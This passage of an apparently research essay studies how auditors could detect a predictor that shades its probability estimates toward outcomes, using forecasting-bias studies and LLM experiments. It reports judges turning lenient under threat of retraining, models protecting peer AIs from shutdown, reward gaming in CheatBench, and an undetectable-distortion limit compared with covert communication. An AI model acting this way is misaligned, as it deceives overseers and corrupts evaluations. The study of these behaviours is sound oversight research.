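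An auditor with access to the predictor can always ask new questions, although getting reference answers may take a lot of work or money. The new questions should include some for which the leading explanations predict different errors. If most of A's factories are in the north, "A wins" and "northern goods get through" will fit the old errors about equally well. Asking about a shipment from one of A's southern factories would help to tell them apart. Once a single outcome stands out, the auditor can reverse its stakes.

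### When the tester cannot trace the consequences

All these methods work only if the auditor can find the right stakes signs, or a rule that produces them. Suppose that delaying certain drums of solvent would push a paint factory into a new contract, which two years later would leave A as the region's only supplier. If the predictor can calculate this and the auditor can't, the predictor's estimates might run high for one drum and low for the next. The errors would look random, because they would have almost no correlation with any rule the auditor could compute, and no goal on the list would explain them.

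*Outcome Indistinguishability* describes a similar limit. Suppose half of all cases are certain to end in harm and the other half certain not to, but nobody can tell them apart in a reasonable time. A predictor that returns 50% for every case is wrong by 50 points each time, yet no feasible test on the results would reveal the error. Cryptography can produce such patterns deliberately, but the same difficulty could arise if a predictor models markets better than its auditor does. Bengio and colleagues accept that their predictor's hidden layers might contain conclusions that never appear in its answers.

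Studying events closer to the present is only a limited help. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects a distant outcome only through some intermediate events, it is at least as goal-directed toward those events as toward the outcome. The auditor could therefore study which shipments the carrier releases and ignore what happens two years later. But the preference in the theorem can be any preference over the whole set of release decisions. With 1,000 shipments there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, so some preference will fit whatever the predictor does.

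The auditor could ask the predictor to trace the consequences, much as in the clique example, by asking how likely the factory is to sign a new contract if the drum is late, and how likely A is to become the only supplier if the factory signs. Honest answers would supply the missing stakes signs. If the predictor distorted these answers too, it would make further errors, some of them perhaps on questions the auditor can check. But market forecasts don't break down into easier questions as neatly as clique counts do, and the auditor still has to think of asking about the factory.

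T can't exceed the average size of the errors for any outcome, including one nobody can trace, because multiplying an error by +1 or −1 doesn't change its size. If the predictor is off by four points on average, measured against good reference answers, then T is at most four points on those questions. To lower that limit to one point without naming an outcome, the developers would have to make the predictor four times as accurate.

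## What the errors of human forecasters reveal about their interests

Human forecasters often have interests that are easy to identify. A finance ministry that forecasts a small deficit can put off raising taxes, and a weather channel that forecasts sunshine may get complaints if it rains. Economists and meteorologists have long looked for signs of such interests in forecast errors. They rarely know what the correct forecast would have been, so they usually compare forecasts with results. Some studies define an error as the result minus the forecast, and others do the reverse. Below, an error is always the forecast minus the result, so it is positive when the forecast was too high.

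### Regressing results on forecasts

The standard test comes from Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. It fits a straight line to a record of forecasts and results:

result = a + b × forecast + remaining error

Good forecasts should give an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A forecaster whose growth forecasts are always one point too low gets a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1. A forecaster who exaggerates, forecasting 6% in years when growth averages 5% and 0% in years when it averages 2%, gets a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 2. The test rejects the forecasts if a and b are further from 0 and 1 than chance could plausibly explain. The logistic regression described earlier tests probability forecasts in the same way.

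The line also splits the average squared error into three parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + (1 − b)² × variance of the forecasts + variance of the remaining error

Anyone could remove the first two parts by correcting the forecasts with the fitted line, without learning anything new about the economy.

Mincer and Zarnowitz applied the test to forecasts that business economists, banks and financial magazines made for the years 1953 to 1963. Most of the records failed, mainly because the forecasts of national output and consumer spending were too low. In one set, forecasts of consumer spending averaged $287.6 billion against an actual $296.4 billion, and this steady shortfall made up 76% of the average squared error. There is no obvious party who would have gained from it, and the forecasters may have just underestimated the strong upward trend in spending.

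Like calibration curves, the test uses only forecasts and results, so it can fail to distinguish random errors from errors that favour an outcome. The noisy and slanted predictors from the earlier example would both get an intercept of 0.30 and a slope of zero, although only the slanted one favours A.

### When one kind of mistake costs more

A forecaster can also have a good reason to be wrong more often in one direction. A shop that underestimates demand loses sales and customers, while one that overestimates it pays for extra storage. If lost customers cost more, the shop should aim high. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, estimate this difference in costs from the errors themselves. An earlier version, *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (2002), writes the cost of a mistake in a form equivalent to this:

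- α × |error|^p if the forecast is too low
- (1 − α) × |error|^p if the forecast is too high

The power p is usually 1 or 2. With p = 2 and α = 0.5, the loss is proportional to the squared error, as the Mincer-Zarnowitz test assumes. With α = 0.75, the loss from a forecast that is too low is three times the loss from one that is too high by the same amount.

The method estimates α from the forecaster's errors by assuming that the forecaster chose each forecast to minimise expected loss. When p = 1, raising a forecast slightly adds 1 − α per unit to the loss if the result is below the forecast, and subtracts α per unit if it is above. These effects balance on average when the chance of a result below the forecast is α. So if 15 out of 20 deficit forecasts were too high, the estimate of α is 0.75. When p = 2, the sizes of the errors matter too, and the estimate of α is the share of the total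 absolute error that comes from forecasts that were too high.

Almost any one-sided record can look rational if α is chosen to match it. The test therefore also requires the same α to fit whatever the forecaster knew at the time. If 75% of the forecasts are too high overall, about 75% should be too high both after a year of rising unemployment and after a year of falling unemployment. If the shares are instead 90% and 60%, and chance can't explain the gap, no single α fits and the test rejects rationality.

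Elliott and colleagues tried the method on International Monetary Fund (IMF) and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in the G7, a group of seven large rich economies. The results of the rationality tests changed significantly when the economists allowed for forecasters who consider errors in one direction worse than equal errors in the other. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), by the same economists, shows that even a small difference of this kind can distort the results of the standard tests, so the tests can hardly distinguish these forecasters from irrational ones.

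An estimate of α doesn't show why a forecaster minds errors in one direction more than the other. Both a ministry that fears an unexpected deficit and one that wants an excuse to cut taxes have an α. But if this asymmetry causes the lean, the lean should grow with uncertainty, which a tester can check. With p = 1, α = 0.75 and normally distributed uncertainty, the best forecast is 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.67 points if the standard deviation is one point and 2 points if it is three.

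### Elections and friends of the United States

The studies closest to stakes reversal look for an interest that varies from case to case. *The political economy of IMF forecasts* (Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland, 2008) examined the IMF's growth and inflation forecasts for up to 157 countries from 1999 to 2005. The IMF lends to governments in difficulty, and the United States is its largest shareholder, with about 17% of the votes and a veto over major decisions. IMF staff use their judgement to adjust the output of an economic model, so politics could influence the forecasts.

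A low inflation forecast before an election presumably helps the government in power. If the IMF wanted to please the United States, it should therefore lower its inflation forecasts for friendly governments facing elections and perhaps raise them for unfriendly ones. In the notation of T, the outcome under test is "governments friendly to the United States stay in office and unfriendly ones lose". The stakes sign is −1 for friendly governments and +1 for unfriendly ones, and the stakes are highest just before an election.

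Dreher and colleagues measured friendship by how often a country voted with the United States in the United Nations General Assembly, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also recorded how much of the year fell within the twelve months before a national election. In their main regressions, they gave each country its own baseline, so consistently overestimating inflation in Kenya, for example, could not produce the result.

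The effect of an election changed sign depending on how closely a country was aligned with the United States. For the least aligned country, a full pre-election year raised the inflation forecast by 5.2 percentage points relative to actual inflation. For the most closely aligned country, it lowered the forecast by 5.3 points, though this estimate was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.112). A different estimation method gave a similar pattern.

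By that method, an election has no effect on the forecast for a country with a voting score of about 0.52. Kenya scored 0.21 and had an election at the end of 2002, so the election accounts for about 3.5 points of over-forecasting, partly offset by the general effect of its voting record. The IMF's forecast was 3 points too high. France scored 0.54, and the model predicts a forecast 1.8 points too low before its 2002 election. The election contributes only about 0.1 points of that. The rest comes from the general effect of voting with the United States, which is not statistically significant here. Among the countries that Dreher and colleagues list as examples, then, elections seem to have hurt those that vote against the United States more than they helped those that vote with it.

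The design resembles stakes reversal because a forecaster who was always too optimistic, or always too pessimistic, would not make errors that change sign with a country's alliances. Its weakness is that the alliances were not randomly assigned. Inflation often rises after elections, and the IMF may expect this everywhere. If countries friendly with the United States differ from others in how their governments spend or their central banks behave, applying the same rule of thumb about elections to every country could make forecasts too high for some and too low for others, even without favouritism.

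The other results are mixed. Growth forecasts showed no clear election effect. They were generally more optimistic for countries that voted with the United States, but this reversed in one analysis that left out countries with high credit risk. Temporary membership of the UN Security Council, which earlier work had linked to easier IMF loans, had no consistent effect. Inflation forecasts were lower for countries with fixed exchange rates, which a forecast of high inflation could destabilise. The IMF may have been protecting these countries, or its staff may have had too much faith in fixed exchange rates. Dreher and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. Insiders had told them that adjustments take place, but they could not show that anyone had deliberately adjusted a particular forecast.

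### Budgets under a deficit limit

Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, studied governments' forecasts of their own budgets in 33 countries. On average, the budget balance turned out worse than forecast, and the gap widened with the distance of the forecast:

| Forecast horizon | Over-optimism about the budget, % of GDP | Over-optimism about growth, percentage points |
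|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Two years | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Three years | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. Unequal penalties for errors in the two directions would produce the same widening, as the calculation with α shows. Frankel also mentions the more innocent possibility that an official forecast is really a target, set high to motivate spending departments that then overspend anyway.

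Governments' interest in optimistic forecasts varies partly because of the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact, which limits the deficits of countries that use the euro to 3% of GDP. A government over the limit can appear to comply by forecasting that its deficit will soon fall. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, which draws on Frankel's later work, reports that most euro countries with deficits above 3% kept forecasting deficits below it every year until the crisis of 2010. The errors put the forecasts on the side of the limit that suited the governments.

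Frankel found that over-optimism in countries under the pact grew during booms. For each percentage point that output was above trend, their two-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by an extra 0.5% of GDP. Frankel concludes that the pact's rule makes the bias worse. But the regression has no separate term for booms in other countries, so it can't show that the pact made the difference. The figure for all 33 countries together was about 0.26% of GDP, which suggests a larger effect under the pact but isn't a test of the difference.

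Comparing forecasts over time gives stronger evidence. In the five years before countries joined the euro, Frankel found no over-optimism in their budget forecasts, although their growth forecasts were too high. Admission depended on the actual deficit, so an optimistic budget forecast would have gained them little. After they joined, an optimistic forecast could help a government put off unpopular cuts. Joining therefore resembles introducing an incentive to be optimistic, though it also changed much else.

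Budget rules don't always bias forecasts in the same direction. Frankel cites research showing that Canada overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. The government may have cared more about avoiding a larger deficit than forecast than about publishing an optimistic forecast.

Frankel proposes taking the forecasts away from politicians, as Chile did in 2000. Independent panels there estimate the trend in output and the long-run price of copper, Chile's main export. If anything, Chile's forecasts have been pessimistic, with one-year budget forecasts too low by 1.4% of GDP on average. But that average covers 1977 to 2009, mostly before the panels existed. It shows that official forecasts need not be optimistic, but is weaker evidence that the panels kept Chile's from being so.

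### Too much rain

Weather forecasters publish probabilities, so their errors are closer to a predictor's. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. The channel's forecasts overstated the chance of rain overall, and significantly so from April to September. In forecasts for the next few days, probabilities between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% and above 90% were not.

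A commercial channel has a motive to overstate the chance of rain, since a viewer who gets soaked is likely to be angrier than one who carries an umbrella for nothing. The channel might also think a higher number is more useful because it prompts people to take precautions. Either way, the channel would be adjusting the forecast to fit its own view of which error is worse, even though people use the forecast for different decisions. Someone who would carry an umbrella at a 10% chance of rain and cancel a picnic at 30% needs the actual probability for both decisions.

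Unequal costs of this kind should leave a recognisable pattern. For a yes-or-no event with p = 2, the cheapest forecast multiplies the correct odds by α/(1 − α), which is a constant shift in log-odds. If understating the chance of rain costs twice as much as overstating it, the odds double:

| Correct probability | Cheapest forecast |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 95% |

The largest errors, in percentage points, should therefore be in the middle of the range. Bickel and Kim found good calibration there, so a single fixed difference in how bad the two kinds of error are does not explain their results.

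Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, collected almost 13 million forecasts from the channel, a second company and the National Weather Service, a public agency. Comparing forecasters is a good way to look for motives, because they face the same weather under different pressures. *TWC East North Central*, a table from the same project, covers the channel's forecasts for Iowa, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin up to nine days ahead. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained 14% of the time, and when it gave 100%, it rained 77% of the time. But when it gave 0%, it rained 10% of the time. A forecaster who wanted to keep viewers from getting wet would be unlikely to give 0% on those days.

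The conference version of the comparison attributes the forecast errors reported in the 2008 study to the channel's policies and tools. For example, Bickel and colleagues note that the channel artificially avoided forecasts of 50%. Rules like this can distort probabilities without favouring any outcome. They may not explain the lean toward rain in the warmer months, when rain would disrupt more outdoor plans. But summer showers may also be harder to forecast, so both the stakes and the uncertainty could change with the season.

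### Outcomes that sway people with nothing to gain

People's estimates can depend on an outcome even when they have no stake in it. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2022) reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants in total. In the first, 169 people read about a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river that flooded two years earlier. The farmer decides that a flood is unlikely this year and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and two children.

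Everyone then estimated how likely a flood had been from an objective point of view. Those who read about the deaths gave higher probabilities and judged the farmer more negligent and more to blame. They had no stake in the farm and could not change what had happened. Asking another group to estimate the probability before they learned the ending did not significantly reduce the effect. Having an expert state what the probability had been reduced it most.

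Kneer and Skoczeń argue that this is a bias and not just how people understand probability. When 84 people saw both versions side by side, the difference in their estimates of objective probability was no longer statistically significant, and 79% gave the two farms estimates within five points of each other. The argument is reasonable, but part of the effect could be sound reasoning, because a flood is also evidence about the risk. Suppose a reader thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, an average of 12.5%. By Bayes' rule, learning of a flood should raise that average to 17%. A reader who sees both farms and assumes they share the same risk should then give both the same number, as most participants roughly did.

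The first experiment also can't separate the effect of the harm from the effect of the flood, since the harmless version had no flood. Either way, an auditor who uses people to supply reference answers should collect their probabilities before anyone opens the crates. Otherwise the answers will be biased toward whatever the inspectors found.

### Telling the explanations apart

Forecasters may keep erring in one direction because they prefer an outcome, because errors in the other direction would have worse consequences, or because they lack information. Missing information is especially easy to mistake for bias when the tester compares forecasts with results, as in the earlier example of the newspapers that over-reported B's accidents.

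More data of the same kind won't separate these explanations, but changing the conditions can. Suppose a forecaster's estimates are two points too high on average. In an idealised case, the average error would respond to each change as follows:

| What changes | Preference for an outcome | Unequal costs | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| High estimates now work against the outcome | −2 | +2 | +2 |
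| Overestimates now cost more than underestimates | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| The forecaster gets the missing facts | +2 | +2 | 0 |

In real cases, new facts also reduce uncertainty, which shrinks the error that arises when forecasters treat one kind of mistake as worse than another. This suggests testing whether they still shade their estimates when the evidence leaves almost no doubt. Guarding against the worse mistake gives them little reason to do so then, but a preference for one outcome still does.

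A tester may not know how much the forecaster minds each kind of error, or be able to change it. Patton and Timmermann show that tests are still possible under certain assumptions about the quantity being forecast. For example, suppose that quantity is equally uncertain in every period. A forecaster who minds overestimates more than underestimates, or the reverse, and always to the same degree, will then shift every forecast by the same amount. Errors that vary with facts the forecaster already had must therefore have some other cause.

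In human institutions, conditions rarely change one at a time. An election raises the stakes of an inflation forecast, but it may also lead a government to spend more, which makes inflation harder to predict. The forecaster may face more blame for a mistake, too. The carrier's auditor can avoid this problem by changing only who gets the freight credit and tossing a coin to decide when.

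## Whether current language models shift their estimates toward outcomes

Unlike a finance ministry, a language model can be asked the same question thousands of times with only one sentence changed. Several teams have tested whether models' judgments shift when someone's job, money or survival depends on them. They often do, sometimes by a point or two and sometimes by much more. But none of the experiments described here combines good reference answers with fully reversed stakes, so structured error could explain all of these shifts.

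### Early tests on simple learners

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike (2020) asked in *Hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift* whether a learning program would exploit a chance to change its own future inputs. A program that recommends news articles, for instance, could improve its score by choosing better articles or by making its readers easier to please.

One of the proposed "unit tests", a programmer's term for small checks of a single property, has a program repeatedly choose between two moves. One gives more reward immediately, while the other gives less but increases the reward available in the next round. The program's objective counts only the current round, so it should always choose the immediate reward. If it doesn't, it is giving up reward now to get better conditions later, although nobody asked it to.

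A short-sighted learner could fail the test by investing in later rounds once the researchers added an outer training loop that kept the versions with the best scores over many rounds. Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, sometimes failed too. Both passed when the researchers repeatedly moved each learner between several copies of the environment, so that it rarely faced the consequences of its own choices. The Scientist AI design relies on a similar principle, since it forbids feedback about what happens after an answer.

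Much of the later work tests finished language models. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2020 paper among the roots of research on reward gaming, where a system gets a high score without doing the intended work. The researchers planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing another candidate's answer, in a range of tasks. The overall cheating scores of nine AI agents ranged from 11% to 78%. The paper also cites training experiments in which rewarding simple forms of gaming led models to tamper with their own reward. These results make it plausible that a model would distort an estimate to get a result, but opening a forbidden file doesn't show that a model's probabilities are distorted.

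### Judges that know what their verdict will cause

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. Gupta and colleagues had three models each label the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, for 18,240 judgments in all. One set mentioned no stakes. The others added that models with low scores would be retrained, that they would be permanently withdrawn, or that models with high scores would reach millions of users. The judges mostly became more lenient when told of the stakes, whether the consequences were for low scores or high ones.

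On the two sets of safety questions, the largest shift came from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model judging borderline-harmful answers. It rated 33.1% of them unsafe when the instructions mentioned no stakes and 23.3% when the instructions said high scores would lead to wider use. On a third set, of ordinary questions, the same change of instructions lowered DeepSeek-V3's rate for flawed answers from 73.8% to 61.3%. The typical shift was much smaller. The paper's summary reports average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two safety sets, but its detailed tables for those sets average about 1.6 points, with 2.7 on one set and 0.5 on the other.

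By a count of the same tables, judges became more lenient in 46 of 72 comparisons, became stricter in 16 and did not change in 10. The paper's significance test counts the 10 unchanged comparisons as lenient. It also treats the comparisons as independent, although the three stakes conditions share a baseline. A judge that happened to be strict in the baseline run would therefore look lenient in all three conditions.

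The right verdict was known in advance for most of the answers, and the results suggest a looser standard more than favouritism towards the models being judged. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly called 10% of the clearly safe answers in one set unsafe when there were no stakes and 7.3% when there were, so leniency made it more accurate on that set. With stakes, it also missed more of the overtly harmful answers. On the ordinary questions, all three judges called harmless refusals unsafe more often in every stakes condition, which would hurt the judged model. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 55% to 66% when low scores meant withdrawal.

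The experiment didn't include a placebo sentence of the same length, which might have had the same effects. Gupta and colleagues also searched the DeepSeek-R1 model's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the stakes and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But their search terms included "production" and "consequence", which should turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so a count of zero may mean that the search didn't work.

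In a second group of experiments, the judge has a relationship with the system it is judging. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues report that all the leading models they tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, although nobody had asked them to. The test most relevant to estimates is in *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong. A model scores 20 pieces of another system's work against a benchmark, knowing that the system will be retired if its score falls below a threshold. The testers chose work that deserved to fail, so the model's score can be compared with a reference answer.

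Models in the replication biased their evaluations in favour of the other AI system, more so if the two had cooperated well. The replication then replaced the AI system with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the level of protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI system. But with 50 runs per condition and rates near one half, the margin of error on this difference is about 20 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable preference for AI systems.

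Here too, a higher score always helped the colleague. Without reversed stakes, the tilt could be general generosity toward a trusted colleague.

### Models judging their own work

Language models that judge answers often choose their own over another model's. This could be a bias toward the outcome in which the judge's own answer wins, but a model that gives better answers should choose its own more often. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the apparent favouritism of stronger models was justified because their answers were better. Judges' favouritism toward their own wrong answers persisted mainly on questions they handled badly.

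Even when a judge votes for its own wrong answer, it may not be favouring itself, because a judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated favouritism from this inability by taking questions the judge had got wrong and replacing its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the only problem is that the judge can't recognise the solution, it should vote for the substitute about as often as it voted for its own answer.

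Across 37,448 pairs of answers, about 90% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the wrong answer came from another model. The rest was concentrated in certain models. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B had an average probability of 62% of voting for its own wrong answers, against about 43% for other models' wrong answers. This 19-point difference is based on only 50 questions. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on news summaries. Its probability of voting for an inferior summary was about 49% when the summary was its own and 67% when it was another model's.

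The remaining preference could still be structured error, because a judge may find its own wrong answer convincing for the same reason it gave that answer. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were similar but noisier, which suggests that the preference comes from some other familiar feature, such as style. They had exact reference answers for mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, but for translations and open-ended requests they relied on the votes of other models, which may have their own biases.

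*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) told each judge which of two summaries it had written, and the judges still favoured their own. The team used judges from other model families as the reference, ran every pair in both orders, and dropped the pairs where the order changed the verdict. But the team didn't use substitutes like Roytburg's, so some of that preference may also be due to confusion.

Winning had no consequences for a model in these comparisons. To test whether a judge distorts its verdicts to favour an outcome, researchers would need to attach a consequence to winning and then reverse it, for example by telling the judge in half of the cases that the developers will retire whichever model wins.

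### Forecasts in which the user has a stake

CheatBench includes the closest match here to the carrier's problem. One of its questions, from *Value Leakage* (2026) by Jan Betley and colleagues, is how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. In some versions, the user first mentions a plan to invest in one of six AI companies, and the investment will pay off only if the bubble doesn't burst soon. Seven other questions are about events such as a crewed landing on Mars by 2040. Some versions of these include a statement that the user works in the field and expects, or doubts, that the event will happen.

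Phan and colleagues collected 100 replies to each of 28 prompts from every model. They measured each shift as a share of the largest shift possible in that direction, so a fall from 40% to 36% counts as 10%. The nine models' average scores ranged from 9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to 35% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model's 2,800 replies make its average precise but cover only eight questions. The team also chose the seven forecasts because models' answers to them had moved in both directions in earlier trials, so typical questions would probably produce smaller shifts.

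On the bubble question, models lowered their estimates for investors. In earlier trials, Phan and colleagues found that every model also lowered its estimate for a user who was betting against the AI companies. Flattery could explain the lower estimates for investors, but it would have raised the estimate for this user. Phan and colleagues suggest that the models may have been discouraging the user's plan, whatever it was.

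Another explanation fits equally well, because both shifts help AI companies. A low estimate encourages the first user to buy AI shares and discourages the second from betting against them. The judging experiments had the same problem, since leniency helped the judged model under every condition. Reversing the stakes would separate the explanations. For example, the user could toss a coin to decide whether the money goes to an AI company after an estimate below 30% or after a higher one.

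The existing design could also show whether a model favours its own maker, since eight of the nine models come from the six companies named in the prompts. If Claude lowered its estimate most for an investment in Anthropic, and Grok for one in xAI, a general reaction to money could not explain the pattern. CheatBench's score averages over the companies, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

The seven other forecasts have a different weakness, because an expert's opinion is evidence that a good predictor should take into account. A neuroscientist who expects an Alzheimer's treatment soon, for example, may know something relevant. Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini reacted much more strongly to sceptics than to optimists. They moved 22–34% of the possible distance toward a sceptic and 1–7% toward an optimist. From a starting estimate of 50%, that is a fall of 11 to 17 points or a rise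 of at most 3.5. Without a reference answer, nobody can tell which of these reactions is the mistake.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) test for flattery by attributing the same belief either to the user or to a named third person. If the belief is equally good evidence from both, any extra shift toward it when the user holds it is flattery. They tested mostly small models on how conversations would end and on moral and cultural judgments.

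For GPT-4o-mini, about four-fifths of the total shift appeared when someone other than the user held the opinion. Attributing the opinion to the user added only 0.075 in log-odds, enough to move an estimate from 50% to 52%. For the smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, the same change added 1.16, enough to move 50% to 76%. Even this comparison may not isolate flattery, because a user might know more about a case than a stranger.

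To get the paper's reference answer, the team asked each model for its prior and the likelihood of the evidence, then applied Bayes' rule to those figures. Comparing the model's estimate with this answer tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it is right. Flattery made the inconsistency worse when a model had overreacted to the evidence, but usually moved the estimate closer to the Bayesian answer, by accident, when the model had underreacted.

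All such tests could be affected if models simply overestimate or underestimate the probability of whichever outcome they are asked about. *OptimismBench* asked models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure in 60 everyday scenarios. It reports scores from −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, and calls negative scores pessimistic and positive ones optimistic. But the score is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so a model scores +15 whether it gives 70% to success and 45% to failure or the reverse.

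The score therefore measures how much models overrate whatever event the question names, and it can't identify a preference for good outcomes. When the scenario stated the probability, the models repeated it and the error disappeared. An auditor who asks only about the chance of harm could easily mistake this overrating for a distortion, because high answers would favour the same outcome every time.

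### How far the evidence goes

The experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Reference answer | Were the stakes reversed? | Possible structured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | For most answers | No, leniency always helped the judged model | A looser standard when stakes are mentioned |
| *Peer preservation in LLMs* | Yes | No | Generosity toward colleagues |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Exact for some tasks, other models' votes for the rest | No stakes stated | Familiar style |
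| Phan and colleagues, bubble question | No | The user's interest was, but low estimates still helped AI companies | Lower estimates when money is mentioned |
| Atwell and colleagues | The model's own Bayesian answer | No stakes stated | Extra weight on the user's opinion |
| *OptimismBench* | No | No stakes stated | Overrating the event named |

None of them tests risk estimates while changing only what the estimate will cause. The bubble question comes closest, but it changes what the user wants, and the model has to infer the effect of each answer. Language models respond to information about stakes and about the people involved, but it is still unknown whether they work out which answer would bring about an outcome and then move toward that answer.

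### Imitating people and pleasing the user

Even if a careful test found that a model's estimates move toward an outcome, the model might not have a goal that persists from one question to the next. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* traces goal-like behaviour partly to the human text that models learn to imitate, much of it written by people who want things. People often judge a colleague leniently when that colleague might be fired, so a model that imitates them may do the same. The replication found similar results for AI systems and human employees, which fits this explanation but would also fit a general wish to protect others.

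The easier alternative explanation to test is that the model shifts its estimates to please the user. The carrier's auditor could run the freight-credit test with some users who hope that A wins and others who hope that B does. If the model were trying to please them, its estimates would shift toward A for the first group and toward B for the second, and the shifts would cancel on average. If the model itself favoured A, its estimates would shift toward A for both groups.

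Imitation is harder to rule out, because a model might have learned a slant toward A from its training text and would then show it with every user. The auditor could test for this by tying the outcome to the estimate in a way that no text would have taught. For example, A might get the credit if the estimate's last digit is odd or, under the reversed rule, if it is even. People who shade their estimates push them up or down, so a model that copies them should not favour 31% over 30%. If odd digits became more common when they helped A, and even digits became more common under the reversed rule, the model would probably be working out what helps A.

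Even that result might come from a character that the model plays only in certain conversations. To rule this out, the auditor would need to find the same preference across unrelated topics, with different instructions and no user who cares about the result. Whether the preference is a standing goal or a habit copied from people hardly matters for a single shipment, since A benefits either way, but it matters for predicting where else the preference will appear. A standing goal would affect questions that look nothing like the test, while a copied habit should appear mainly where people would show it.

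### What carries over to Scientist AI

None of these models was trained as the Scientist AI proposal requires, so the size of their shifts is not an estimate of how large the shifts would be in a predictor that was.

Leaving out the later training that makes models helpful and agreeable would probably not be enough to stop them favouring particular outcomes. *OptimismBench* compared 11 models before and after this training. The early versions had scores between −33.7 and +16.1, and the later training changed them by between −16 and +53 points, though some early versions often failed to give a usable answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracted outside judges' verdicts from the scores models gave themselves, and also found some self-preference before and after the later training. If the bias comes from imitating human text, the initial training on that text has to change too, as LawZero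 proposes.

LawZero argues that nothing in its predictor's training would make it goal-seeking, because the objective is never to reproduce human writing. The system is still being built, and LawZero's research page lists no test on a prototype. The most informative test would train two networks of the same size on the same source text, one by imitation and one by LawZero's method, and ask both the same reversed questions. If imitation causes the shifts in estimates, they should appear only in the first network. Finding them in both would mean the cause has to be something both training methods share.

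## How much distortion can stay below detection

Every test has a smallest distortion it can reliably detect, so a predictor that passes may still have a smaller one. The carrier needs to know how many decisions a distortion of that size could change. The number is small if the distortion is spread evenly over all the answers, but it can be much larger if it is concentrated where decisions are close. A distortion confined to a few answers is the hardest to rule out.

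### The square-root limit

With a 5% false positive rate, T detects a distortion four times in five if the distortion is 2.49 standard errors, the sum of the 1.645 and 0.842 in the sample-size formula. Over n checked questions, an even distortion will often escape if it is below

δ = 2.49σ/√n

Added up over all n answers, the shift at this limit is

n × δ = 2.49σ√n

The total distortion that can stay hidden therefore grows only as the square root of the number of answers. If the carrier ships 100 times as much and the auditor checks every shipment, the hidden total grows tenfold, while the share of shipments affected falls to a tenth of what it was.

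Suppose the carrier that releases shipments under 30% handles a million shipments. Its estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a noise level of five percentage points. Even with an exact reference answer for every shipment, the auditor could easily miss a distortion of 0.000124, about an eightieth of a percentage point. A shift that small changes a decision only if the estimate was within 0.000124 of the threshold, on the side that hurts A. About 124 of the million shipments are that close.

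If the auditor checks only 10,000 shipments, the limit rises to 0.00124, and about 1,240 of the million decisions could change. With 10,000 reversed pairs, whose differences have a standard deviation of three points, about 370 decisions could change.

The predictor's random errors change about 40,000 of the million decisions. Roughly half of those changes help A, but the number that help A and the number that don't typically differ by about 200 through chance alone, so an auditor who only counted changed decisions would be unlikely to notice another 124 in A's favour. T does better because it uses the size of every error, including those that changed no decision.

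The limit is not sharp, since the test would still detect a distortion half as large about a third of the time. Some tolerances are too small to test this way. If the carrier could accept no more than 50 changed decisions in a million, the auditor would need exact references for about 6.2 million shipments, which is more than the carrier has. Reversed pairs would reduce that number to about 556,000.

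### The same law in covert communication

A similar result holds for hidden radio messages. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender, a receiver, and a warden who listens to the channel to detect whether anyone is transmitting. In n uses of a noisy channel, the sender can get only about √n bits through reliably without being detected. If the sender tries to transmit more and n is large, either the warden almost certainly notices or the receiver can't read the message reliably. Steganography, which hides messages in files such as images, has a similar limit, with only about √n of a file's n symbols able to change without detection.

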